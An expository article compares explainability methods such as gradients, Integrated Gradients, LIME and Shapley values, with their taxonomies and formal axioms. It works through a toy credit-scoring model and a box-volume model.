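# Comparing explainability methods: stated properties and observed behaviour

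## What do explainability methods compute?

An explainability method takes a machine-learning model, usually along with one input, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. Research on these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. The field exists because the most accurate models are often too large for anyone to read. For example, a bank may use a model that its own engineers cannot follow to refuse a loan, and then have to give the applicant a reason.

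A *model*, in this sense, is a function. The lender describes each applicant by a row of facts such as income and payment record, and each of these is a *feature*. The model turns the row into a number, the *prediction*, which here is a credit score. Real credit models can have hundreds of features, but an invented one with two is enough to show what each method calculates. Let $x_1$ be yearly income in tens of thousands of euros, let $x_2$ be the number of years since the applicant last missed a payment, and let the score be

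$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 4) \cdot x_2 .$$

Income counts only up to 40,000 euros. The lender grants a loan at 10 points or more. An applicant who earns 60,000 euros and has two clean years scores 4 × 2 = 8 points, so the lender refuses the loan.

Nobody needs a special method to explain that formula. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the terms "interpretable" and "glass-box" for models like this, whose designers keep the decision logic explicit and small enough for a person to follow. A *post-hoc* method works on a finished model, whether or not anyone designed it to be readable. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer glass-box models where feasible, but many models, including large language models, have no known readable design, and post-hoc methods are often the only tool for explaining them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP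 Systems*, call readability by design "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example is attention, the weights that determine how heavily a language network draws on each word. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one prediction, such as this refusal, and a *global* explanation covers the model as a whole. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) adds a level in between, for a subgroup of the data. Local and global explanations can differ widely even for a toy model. Extra income makes no difference for this applicant but a large difference for someone who earns 20,000 euros.

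Most of the methods below are *feature attributions*, which are local explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, and together they named 16 different techniques for it.

### Attributions from gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives

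$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

each of which measures how fast the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the rest stay put. For the refused applicant the gradient is 0 for income, which is already above the ceiling, and 4 for clean years. In an image classifier the features are pixels, so the gradient yields one number per pixel, and software paints these numbers over the picture as a heatmap, often under the name of saliency map or sensitivity map.

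Zero is the correct rate of change for income, but it is an odd measure of what income contributed, since an applicant with no income would score 0. Researchers call this saturation, when a feature matters a lot overall but the function is flat at the point in question.

*Gradient times input* turns the rate into an amount by multiplying it with the feature's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

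In a linear model, where the prediction is a weighted sum, this product is exactly each feature's contribution to the sum. The applicant gets 0 for income and 8 for clean years. The multiplication also gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format codes black as 0, the ball can never be highlighted on the map, however much the classifier relies on it.

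The same paper introduced SmoothGrad as a remedy for speckle. Gradient maps of image networks tend to look noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives can swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart. Their method adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

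The user must choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples. Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged both by looking at the maps, because they had no ground truth to score them against. With many samples and a noise level of 2 on both features, the loan applicant gets about 0.32 for income and 3.83 for clean years. Income is no longer zero because some noisy copies fall below the ceiling.

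An attribution always measures credit relative to a *reference input*, written $x'$, which can be a single input or a distribution of inputs. Many papers call it the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training data, or an input suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

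Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, makes the reference explicit. The method draws a straight line from the reference input to the actual one, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

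The reference is an applicant with no income and no clean years. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, income is $6\alpha$ and clean years are $2\alpha$. The gradient of the score with respect to income is $2\alpha$ until income reaches its ceiling at $\alpha = 2/3$, and zero after that. The integral of this gradient is 4/9, so income's attribution is 6 × 4/9 ≈ 2.67. The same calculation gives 5.33 for clean years. The two attributions sum to 8, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score of 0. Attributions that sum to this difference satisfy *completeness*, one of several axioms, or formal conditions, that researchers use to justify attribution methods.

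If the reference is instead a more ordinary customer, who earns 40,000 euros, has one clean year and scores 4, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to income and 4 to clean years. Both pairs of numbers are valid, but the first compares the applicant with a person who has nothing and the second with a typical customer, so a reader needs to know which reference the lender used to interpret either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual words. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors.

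### Attributions from removing features

A more direct approach is to take a feature away and watch the prediction. Occlusion goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network was locating the object or leaning on its surroundings. In the version that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, one feature at a time drops to zero:

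$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}).$$

For the applicant, this gives 8 for income and 8 for clean years, since removing either one lowers the score by 8. The two add up to 16, twice the score being divided. On images, the result also depends on how much is removed at once. Ancona and colleagues show that small and large grey patches produce different maps of the same picture. Each removal requires another run of the model, so some variants take hours for a single image.

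LIME removes features in random combinations and fits a simple model to what happens. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and record each part as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Switch off random selections of parts, and run the model on each altered input $z$.
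3. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ parts to the results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, the method looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros behind $z$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only at local fidelity, meaning that $g$ should track the model in the vicinity of the input; they accept that it may be wrong elsewhere.

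If absent features are set to zero, the loan model has only four combinations of present and absent features. The combination with both features present scores 8, and the other three score 0. With equal weights, the best linear fit gives 4 to income, 4 to clean years and a constant of −2. This fit scores the applicant 6, while the loan model scores them 8. With a narrower $\sigma$, both coefficients move towards 8, the value occlusion gives each feature. The user sets $\sigma$, and the method provides no rule for choosing it.

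The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ stand for the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $d$ be the number of features, with $N$ the full set. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

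The bracketed term is the amount the feature adds when it joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before it when the features are added in random order, so the whole expression is the feature's average contribution over all orders. With two features, there are two orders. If income comes first, it adds 0 and clean years then add 8. In the other order, clean years add 0 and income adds 8, so each feature's average is 4.

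The difficulty is in defining $v(S)$, because a model needs a value for every feature and usually can't take "income unknown" as an input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the features in $S$, and calls the resulting attributions SHAP values. SHAP values divide up the difference between the average prediction over the data and the prediction being explained, so the reference is a distribution. The conditional expectation is hard to compute, and a common shortcut fills in the missing features as though they were independent of the known ones.

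The number of subsets is a further obstacle: twenty features already have about a million. Lundberg and Lee found a way round that ties their method to LIME. They proved that the LIME regression returns Shapley values exactly if the complexity penalty is zero and the weight of a combination with $|z'|$ features present is

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}.$$

This weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the linear model to match the real one in both cases. In the loan example, this removes the constant of −2. The method, Kernel SHAP, then needs only a sample of the combinations, but its result is approximate.

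One applicant and one model have now produced this collection of numbers:

| Method | Income | Clean years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 4 | a rate, not a share |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| SmoothGrad, noise level 2 | 0.32 | 3.83 | a rate, not a share |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 2.67 | 5.33 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (4, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 8 | 8 | 16 |
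| LIME, equal weights | 4 | 4 | 8, plus a constant of −2 |
| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each method is correct by its own formula. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight attribution methods, despite their different formulas, all amount to fitting a linear model to $f$ around the input. The eight include all seven described here, with Kernel SHAP standing for the Shapley value. The methods differ in which neighbouring inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

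### Other kinds of explanation

A partial dependence curve is a global explanation of one feature. The analyst sets income to the same value for every person in the data, averages the predictions, repeats this for other values and plots the averages against income. For the loan model, the curve rises in a straight line up to an income of 40,000 euros and is flat above that.

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome. Another half year without a missed payment would bring the applicant to 4 × 2.5 = 10 points and secure a loan, but no rise in income would be enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactuals as a rare example of a well-specified goal in this field, but add that a counterfactual can be perfectly accurate and still useless, for instance if it requires people to change their age.

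Example-based methods explain a prediction by showing other cases. These may be the training examples that most influenced the prediction, or prototypes, which are typical members of a class. For example, a loan officer might see three past customers whose records pushed the model towards refusal.

Concept-based methods describe a model's behaviour in terms of ideas that people use, such as "striped", whereas an attribution would list pixels. They search the network's internal activity for these ideas. There is no agreed definition of "concept".

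Sparse autoencoders belong to the same family. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can hopefully name. A feature here is a pattern inside the model, not a column of the input. Research attention has moved toward these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 31% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 as concept-based, a category that includes sparse autoencoders, and 18% as feature attribution.

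### Faithful, convincing and useful

Suppose the lender's website tells the applicant, "Your income is too low." Many people would believe this explanation, but it is false because income above 40,000 euros makes no difference. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator trained on explanations written by humans can produce very plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

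Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

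Faithfulness has no single accepted test, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some existing tests and fail others. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure faithfulness in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful. For example, a heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, but not help them decide what to do next.

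Researchers claim or prove many such qualities for their methods, and these are called *stated properties*. *Observed behaviour* is what the implemented method does on actual models, data and users. The two can differ because a property that holds for the published algorithm may not hold for the code that runs, and one that holds for the code may not hold for the explanation as a person uses it.

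Completeness is a theorem about the Integrated Gradients algorithm, and the applicant's exact attributions sum to 8. Code usually approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so its total can differ. With four steps, the code returns 2.25 for income and 6.25 for clean years, a total of 8.5; with twenty steps, the total is 8.26. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Sokol and Flach warn more generally that theoretical guarantees can be lost in implementation, and ask anyone who documents a method to state whether they are describing the algorithm or the code. Even when the sum is correct, it doesn't show which changes would improve the score. An applicant who sees that income contributed 2.67 points might plan to get a raise, but a raise would not change the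 score at all.

Studying what people do with explanations is the expensive part of evaluating them, so *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework tried out on heatmaps for medical images, checks consistency, plausibility and fidelity first. Explanations that do badly on these checks never reach a user study. This saves money only if the checks predict usefulness, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often optimise scores such as faithfulness without verifying that these scores predict usefulness.

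## How are explainability methods classified, and by which properties?

Researchers have proposed many schemes for classifying the dozens of explainability methods. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers with such schemes and found only a few distinctions that recur across them: post-hoc methods versus models that are readable from the start, local versus global explanations, and model-agnostic versus model-specific methods. A *model-agnostic* method, such as LIME, only has to run the model on chosen inputs and read the outputs, so it works on any kind of model. A *model-specific* method uses the model's internals. Integrated Gradients, for example, needs gradients, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees.

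Researchers still use these distinctions, though they are coarse. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) applies them to software that analyses tissue images, and finds that most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Because those methods share the same labels, the labels don't help a pathologist choose among them.

### The Explainability Fact Sheets

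Sokol and Flach proposed a much more detailed classification, in which every explainability method comes with a fact sheet covering 36 numbered properties. They compare the fact sheet to the nutrition label on food, where the reader knows what to expect and where to look. They gathered the properties from earlier papers, including some from the social sciences, and sorted them into five dimensions.

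| Dimension | Codes | Some of the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: does the method suit the task? | F1–F9 | F3, whether it explains data, models or predictions; F5, computing cost; F6, which models it works on; F9, caveats and assumptions |
| Operational: how do people use it? | O1–O10 | O3, static or interactive; O6, intended audience; O8, causal or only actionable; O10, whether the explanation draws on the model, the data or both |
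| Usability: what does the recipient need? | U1–U11 | U1, soundness; U2, completeness; U5, actionability; U7, coherence with what the recipient believes; U8, novelty; U11, brevity |
| Safety: what could go wrong? | S1–S4 | S1, information leakage; S2, misuse; S3, invariance; S4, explanation quality |
| Validation: who has tested it? | V1–V2 | V1, user studies; V2, synthetic experiments |

Soundness (U1) is another name for faithfulness. Completeness (U2) here means how far an explanation carries over to other cases, and is distinct from the axiom of the same name. For example, in the invented loan model, "More income would not have helped" is true of everyone who earns above 40,000 euros but false of an applicant who earns 20,000.

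O8 is included because most explanations are not causal, but users tend to read them as causal. For example, the refused applicant would get a loan after another half year without a missed payment. This follows from the lender's formula and doesn't show that waiting half a year makes anyone more likely to repay.

The safety properties concern what an explanation reveals. A counterfactual for a model with sharp thresholds tends to reveal those thresholds (S1), and someone who collects enough explanations may be able to copy the model or game it (S2). Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer wording as a partial remedy, such as telling the applicant to wait "slightly more" time. This protects the lender but makes the explanation harder for the applicant to act on.

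Sokol and Flach acknowledge such conflicts throughout the list. People accept explanations that fit their beliefs (U7), but they also want to hear something they did not know (U8). A model-agnostic method has to be post-hoc, which puts an extra layer between the model and the reader and can reduce soundness. No method can score well on every property, so a filled-in sheet records a method's compromises.

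Sokol and Flach want each sheet to specify whether it describes the algorithm, the code or a mixture of the two, because code can lack a property that the published method has. For example, counterfactuals in principle suit a conversation. A loan applicant who cannot wait half a year for the suggested change could ask for a different one that would also secure the loan. A program that prints only one counterfactual doesn't allow this, although the published method does. Sheets should also carry version numbers, because an entry that describes code can go out of date when the code changes.

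### The sheet for LIME

Sokol and Flach filled in a complete sheet for LIME as an example. Many of the entries can be worked out from the original LIME paper, such as that LIME is post-hoc, explains only predictions, and gives local explanations. The entries that record where the official code departs from the general idea are more useful.

Under F6, they classify LIME as model-agnostic, meaning it can work with any predictive model. They add that the official code fits a linear regression, so it can explain a classifier only if the classifier outputs probabilities. A lender whose model returns only "grant" or "refuse" could not use the code as it stands.

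F9 describes how LIME's code handles tabular data such as loan records. By default, it sorts each feature into bins, such as incomes between 30,000 and 70,000 euros, and samples altered inputs from the binned data. These samples spread well beyond the neighbourhood of the input, so the fit depends on the distance weights to stay local. The model being explained takes numbers, so the code replaces each bin with a random value from its range. For example, among applicants with two clean years, one copy might get an income of 30,000 euros and score 6, while another gets 50,000 and scores 8. LIME's linear model treats the two as identical because both incomes fall in the same bin.

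Under S3, Sokol and Flach warn that these random draws may make LIME's explanations unstable. The choice of altered inputs is also random, as is the division of images into patches. A user can get the same explanation every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the draws. But a different seed might have produced a different explanation, and there is no reason to think the chosen one is better. Taking more samples should make the explanations more stable, but the sheet contains no minimum number that would guarantee stability, because nobody had worked one out.

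For soundness (U1), Sokol and Flach recommend measuring the squared error between LIME's linear model and the model it explains in three places: around the input, around the nearest point where the decision flips, and over the whole data set. They give no values, and could not, since the error depends on the model being explained. The soundness entry is therefore an instruction to the user rather than a property of LIME. For consistency, they report that no study existed.

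The validation entries in Sokol and Flach's sheet on LIME list three user studies and three simulated ones. In the user studies, people picked the better of two classifiers, improved a classifier by changing its features, and spotted irregularities in a classifier. All six studies come from the paper that introduced LIME, so its inventors ran every test listed. Sokol and Flach cite later work that found LIME's explanations unstable and less local than intended, and they argue that a list of requirements could have prevented some of these problems. That is a guess about what LIME's designers would have done, but the sheet does make the binning visible to users.

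### Sorting by question and by trait

A fact sheet describes one method at a time, whereas Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, classify methods by the kind of explanation a user wants. They built their scheme at IBM Research to accompany AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit of eight methods. The user follows a small decision tree, choosing first between a static and an interactive explanation, then between explaining the data and explaining the model, then between a local and a global explanation, and so on until they reach a group of methods.

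The toolkit's worked example is also set in a bank. A loan officer who wants to check an approval follows the branches "static", "model", "local" and "post-hoc", then picks "samples". This leads to ProtoDash, which finds similar customers in the data. An executive who cares about the model's overall behaviour picks "global" and then "surrogate", which leads to ProfWeight. ProfWeight uses the complex model to train a simpler one that people can read. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change takes the loan officer's route but ends at "features", which leads to the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM looks for the minimum that must be present, and the minimum that must be absent, for the decision to stay the same.

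The applicant's branch is less precise than it looks because Arya and colleagues also place LIME, SHAP, image heatmaps and counterfactuals in it. LIME returns a number for each feature. Only the counterfactual answers the question that led the applicant to this branch, because it describes a change that would secure the loan. Arya and colleagues do not claim that their tree is perfect or complete, and one more fork here would fix this problem.

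Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to merge the schemes that already existed. They reviewed over 70 surveys of the field and arranged the terms they found in the order in which someone would build an explanation system: define the problem, choose the explainer, then measure how good it is. They also classified more than 50 methods by seven criteria. LIME, Integrated Gradients and CEM can all be placed in both schemes, with CEM standing for the counterfactual family:

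| Method | In the 2019 decision tree | In the 2021 table |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | static, model, local, post-hoc, features | classification; post-hoc; local; model-agnostic; feature importance and contrast |
| Integrated Gradients | the same | classification; post-hoc; local; model-specific; feature importance |
| CEM | the same | image classification; post-hoc; local; model-agnostic; feature importance and contrast |

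The decision tree does not distinguish between Integrated Gradients, LIME and CEM. The 2021 table separates Integrated Gradients from the other two, mainly because it needs access to the model's internals. LIME and CEM have the same entries in the table, except that CEM is restricted to images, even though LIME divides a prediction among the input features and CEM looks for what the decision depends on. Schwalbe and Finzel treat contrastive explanations as a separate type of output in their text, but the table lists both methods under both types.

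Classifications of CEM also contradict each other. Schwalbe and Finzel mark it as model-agnostic, but Arya and colleagues, whose toolkit contains it, group it with the "white-box" methods, which generally need access to internals such as the model's loss function. Both could be right about different versions. Sarpong and Commey, who sort attribution methods by their mathematical choices, warn that such classifications depend on which variant and implementation whoever classifies the method takes as standard.

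### Why the schemes disagree

Speith traces much of the disagreement to how researchers build taxonomies. Some taxonomies sort methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model, for instance by altering inputs or using gradients. Others sort by result, such as a list of important features, a simpler substitute model or a set of examples. Others use independent axes like scope and stage, and some combine all three approaches. Speith thinks sorting by result best suits people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need.

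The mixed schemes are the weakest. Several of them list "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual explanation" and "local explanation" as if they were mutually exclusive, though LIME plausibly fits all four. The names can also mislead. "Explanation by simplification" sounds like simplifying the model, but it means fitting a substitute. As a result, different taxonomies list LIME as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as a feature importance method, and a newcomer could easily think they disagree about what LIME does.

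Even schemes with similar categories can classify the same method differently. Speith found that McDermid and colleagues classify Integrated Gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT, a related attribution method, as perturbation-based, whereas Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with those that exploit the model's structure. Either choice is defensible for Integrated Gradients, because it computes gradients at altered inputs.

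Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that keeps the independent axes and adds functioning, result and output format. A method can have several values on the same axis, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature importance. The second is a searchable database of classified methods, for which Speith sees the Fact Sheets as a start. The third is a set of decision trees like those of Arya and colleagues, with separate trees for different fields, where the same question can appear in more than one place.

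These proposals have not settled how to classify explainability methods. Speith's taxonomy puts counterfactuals under feature relevance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith's complaint about misleading names but lists counterfactuals and CEM as example-based methods. Some newer schemes classify things other than methods. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) points out that a taxonomy may classify methods, the explanations a system gives, or the things its users want explained, and that a scheme made for one will not necessarily suit the others.

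*GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations; Zhong, 2026) classifies each operation within a method rather than the method as a whole. It assigns each operation one of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, additional post-hoc analysis, and "aggregation", which selects and words the findings for a particular audience. Every claim in the final explanation should carry a record of its source, the operation that produced it, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations.

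Zhong's framework separates LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals, which share a leaf in the decision tree. For LIME, the data role turns features into a form people can read, and the model role is empty because LIME doesn't use the model's internals. The output role records the original prediction and the responses to altered inputs. Altering the inputs and fitting the linear model count as post-hoc analysis, and aggregation formats the coefficients. Unlike LIME, Integrated Gradients has a filled model role. For a counterfactual, the data role must also specify which features can change and which combinations are plausible, and the post-hoc step is a search.

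The record can also show missing evidence that a category would not reveal. If a model used age, for example, a program might correctly find that the refused applicant would get the loan if they were ten years younger. The record would trace the full search but contain no evidence that this change is possible, and Zhong's rules require the analyst to mark the claim that it is possible as unresolved.

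The evidence for the framework is thin so far. Zhong compared it with two existing schemes, one of them Schwalbe and Finzel's, on three methods chosen for their variety. Zhong did all the coding alone in a single pass and ran no user study. Specialists have already classified Integrated Gradients in opposite ways, so it would be useful to know whether two people who apply the five roles to an unfamiliar method produce the same record.

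### What a label can carry

Sokol and Flach remark that some of their properties are analytical and others empirical, and this difference determines how far a label can be relied on. Reading a method's description is enough to settle whether it is local, post-hoc or model-agnostic, though the dispute over CEM shows that the description must be of the version one intends to run.

"Faithful" is a different kind of claim because its truth depends on the model, the input and the settings as well as the method. With equal weights, LIME's linear model missed the refused applicant's score by two points. If the lender's formula were a plain weighted sum of income and clean years, LIME with the same settings would reproduce every score exactly. So no single entry under "faithful" could be true of LIME in general.

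Another problem is that "stable" has two meanings. Sokol and Flach call a method stable if it returns the same explanation when run again on the same input. Integrated Gradients with a fixed number of steps involves no randomness, so it meets this definition without needing an experiment, whereas LIME's variation has to be measured. Schwalbe and Finzel use stability to mean how little the explanation changes when the input changes. Integrated Gradients has to be tested for this too, because the result depends on how abruptly the model's gradients change between similar inputs. Fixing LIME's random seed makes it stable in Sokol and Flach's sense but may not make it any more stable in Schwalbe and Finzel's.

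Schwalbe and Finzel sensibly list faithfulness and stability among the metrics, as things to measure, and include no column for either in their table of methods. Speith considers adding faithfulness as a further axis, because model-specific methods use the model's internals and so tend to represent the model better. This may be fair as a rule of thumb, but access to the internals doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, gradient times input uses them and still gives the refused applicant's income no credit.

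Defenders can reply that taxonomies were never meant to rank methods. Arya and colleagues offer their tree as a way to find suitable candidate methods, and Sokol and Flach describe the functional properties as a checklist for an engineer with a particular use in mind. Zhong states that mapping a method complements selection and evaluation, but does not establish that its explanations are faithful or understood.

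Read this way, the labels help narrow the choice of methods. If the lender buys its credit scores from another company and can only submit applicant data and receive scores, F6 rules out Integrated Gradients and every other gradient method before anyone runs an experiment. If a regulator also wants an account of the whole model, F4, which records scope, rules out most of the remaining methods.

If the lender instead needs to explain single refusals, occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all remain candidates, because all three are post-hoc, local, model-agnostic feature attributions. Occlusion gives each of the refused applicant's features twice the credit that the other two do, and the lender can't tell from their shared labels which numbers to put in the letter. The Fact Sheets could help more because they also include entries for soundness and validation, but those entries are useful only if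 someone has run the tests on a comparable model. Sokol and Flach expect a method's designers or programmers to be best placed to fill in its sheet.

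## What do the formal guarantees promise?

Proofs can distinguish methods that have all the same labels in the classification schemes. Researchers state axioms that a sensible attribution should satisfy, then prove which methods satisfy them for every possible model.

A model with a squared feature brings out more of the differences than the loan model did. Suppose a model takes the width $x_1$ and the height $x_2$ of a box with a square base and returns its volume:

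$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\, x_2 .$$

A box 2 units wide and 3 units high has a volume of 12. If the reference input is a box of no size at all, (0, 0), the methods give these results:

| Method | Calculation | Width | Height | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ | 12 | 4 | a rate, not a share |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 12 and 3 × 4 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Occlusion | 12 − 0 and 12 − 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
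| Integrated Gradients | $2\int_0^1 12\alpha^2 d\alpha$ and $3\int_0^1 4\alpha^2 d\alpha$ | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley value | average of 0 and 12 for each | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both account for exactly 12 units of volume but divide them differently. If the reference is a flat square, (2, 0), both methods give 0 to width, which is the same in the box and the reference, and 12 to height.

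### Six axioms

Let $\phi_i$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for the model $f$ at the input $x$, measured against the reference $x'$. Most proofs about attribution methods use some of these six axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, or efficiency | Attributions add up to the change in the prediction | $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions | $\phi(af + bg) = a\,\phi(f) + b\,\phi(g)$ |
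| Symmetry | Two features that the model treats alike get equal credit if their values are equal | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ |
| Dummy, or sensitivity (b) | A feature that the model ignores gets no credit | If $f$ does not depend on $x_i$, then $\phi_i = 0$ |
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one feature differs from the reference, and the prediction differs too, that feature gets some credit | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $\phi_i \neq 0$ |
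| Implementation invariance | Two models that always agree get the same attributions | If $f(z) = g(z)$ for all $z$, then $\phi(f) = \phi(g)$ |

Common methods violate even these seemingly obvious properties. The refused loan applicant scores 8, while someone with no income and the same two clean years scores 0. Only income differs, yet the gradient for income is 0, which violates sensitivity (a). Occlusion violates completeness because its attributions for the box add up to 24. Gradient times input also violates completeness, except on linear models.

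Implementation invariance holds for any method that only runs the model or takes its gradients. It can fail for methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that always return the same output. For positive inputs, both compute $\max(0,\, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$, but they subtract the 1 at different stages. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Training could arrive at either network by chance, so a user would see different explanations of identical behaviour.

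Completeness does not in general imply sensitivity (a), as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Sundararajan and colleagues also stated that it does, and Sarpong and Commey repeat this. A complete method could give all the credit to features that never changed. The implication holds for Integrated Gradients because its formula multiplies each attribution by the distance the feature has moved, which is zero for an unchanged feature.

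### What makes the Shapley value unique

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The theorem assumes a value function $v$, which assigns a payoff to every set of players and 0 to the empty set.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. It starts with a game that pays 1 if every member of some group $T$ has joined, and nothing otherwise. Players outside $T$ never add anything, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each of them $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines the division for every game.

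The box is one of these simple games multiplied by 12. A box needs both a width and a height to have volume, so $v$ is 0 until both features are present. The axioms apply to $v$, where the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires a split of 6 and 6 even though the formula squares width and not height. The Shapley value uses the model's output at only four points, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and those outputs are not enough to determine that the formula squares width.

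Lundberg and Lee derived the same values from different axioms. One of these, *consistency*, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if a change to the model never lowers what that feature adds to any set of features. Their theorem also takes $v$ as given.

### What an unknown feature is worth

Someone therefore has to choose $v$ before the theorem can be of any use. There are three common choices, where $x_S$ stands for the known features, which keep their actual values, and $\bar S$ for the unknown ones:

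$$\begin{aligned}
\text{single reference:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]
\end{aligned}$$

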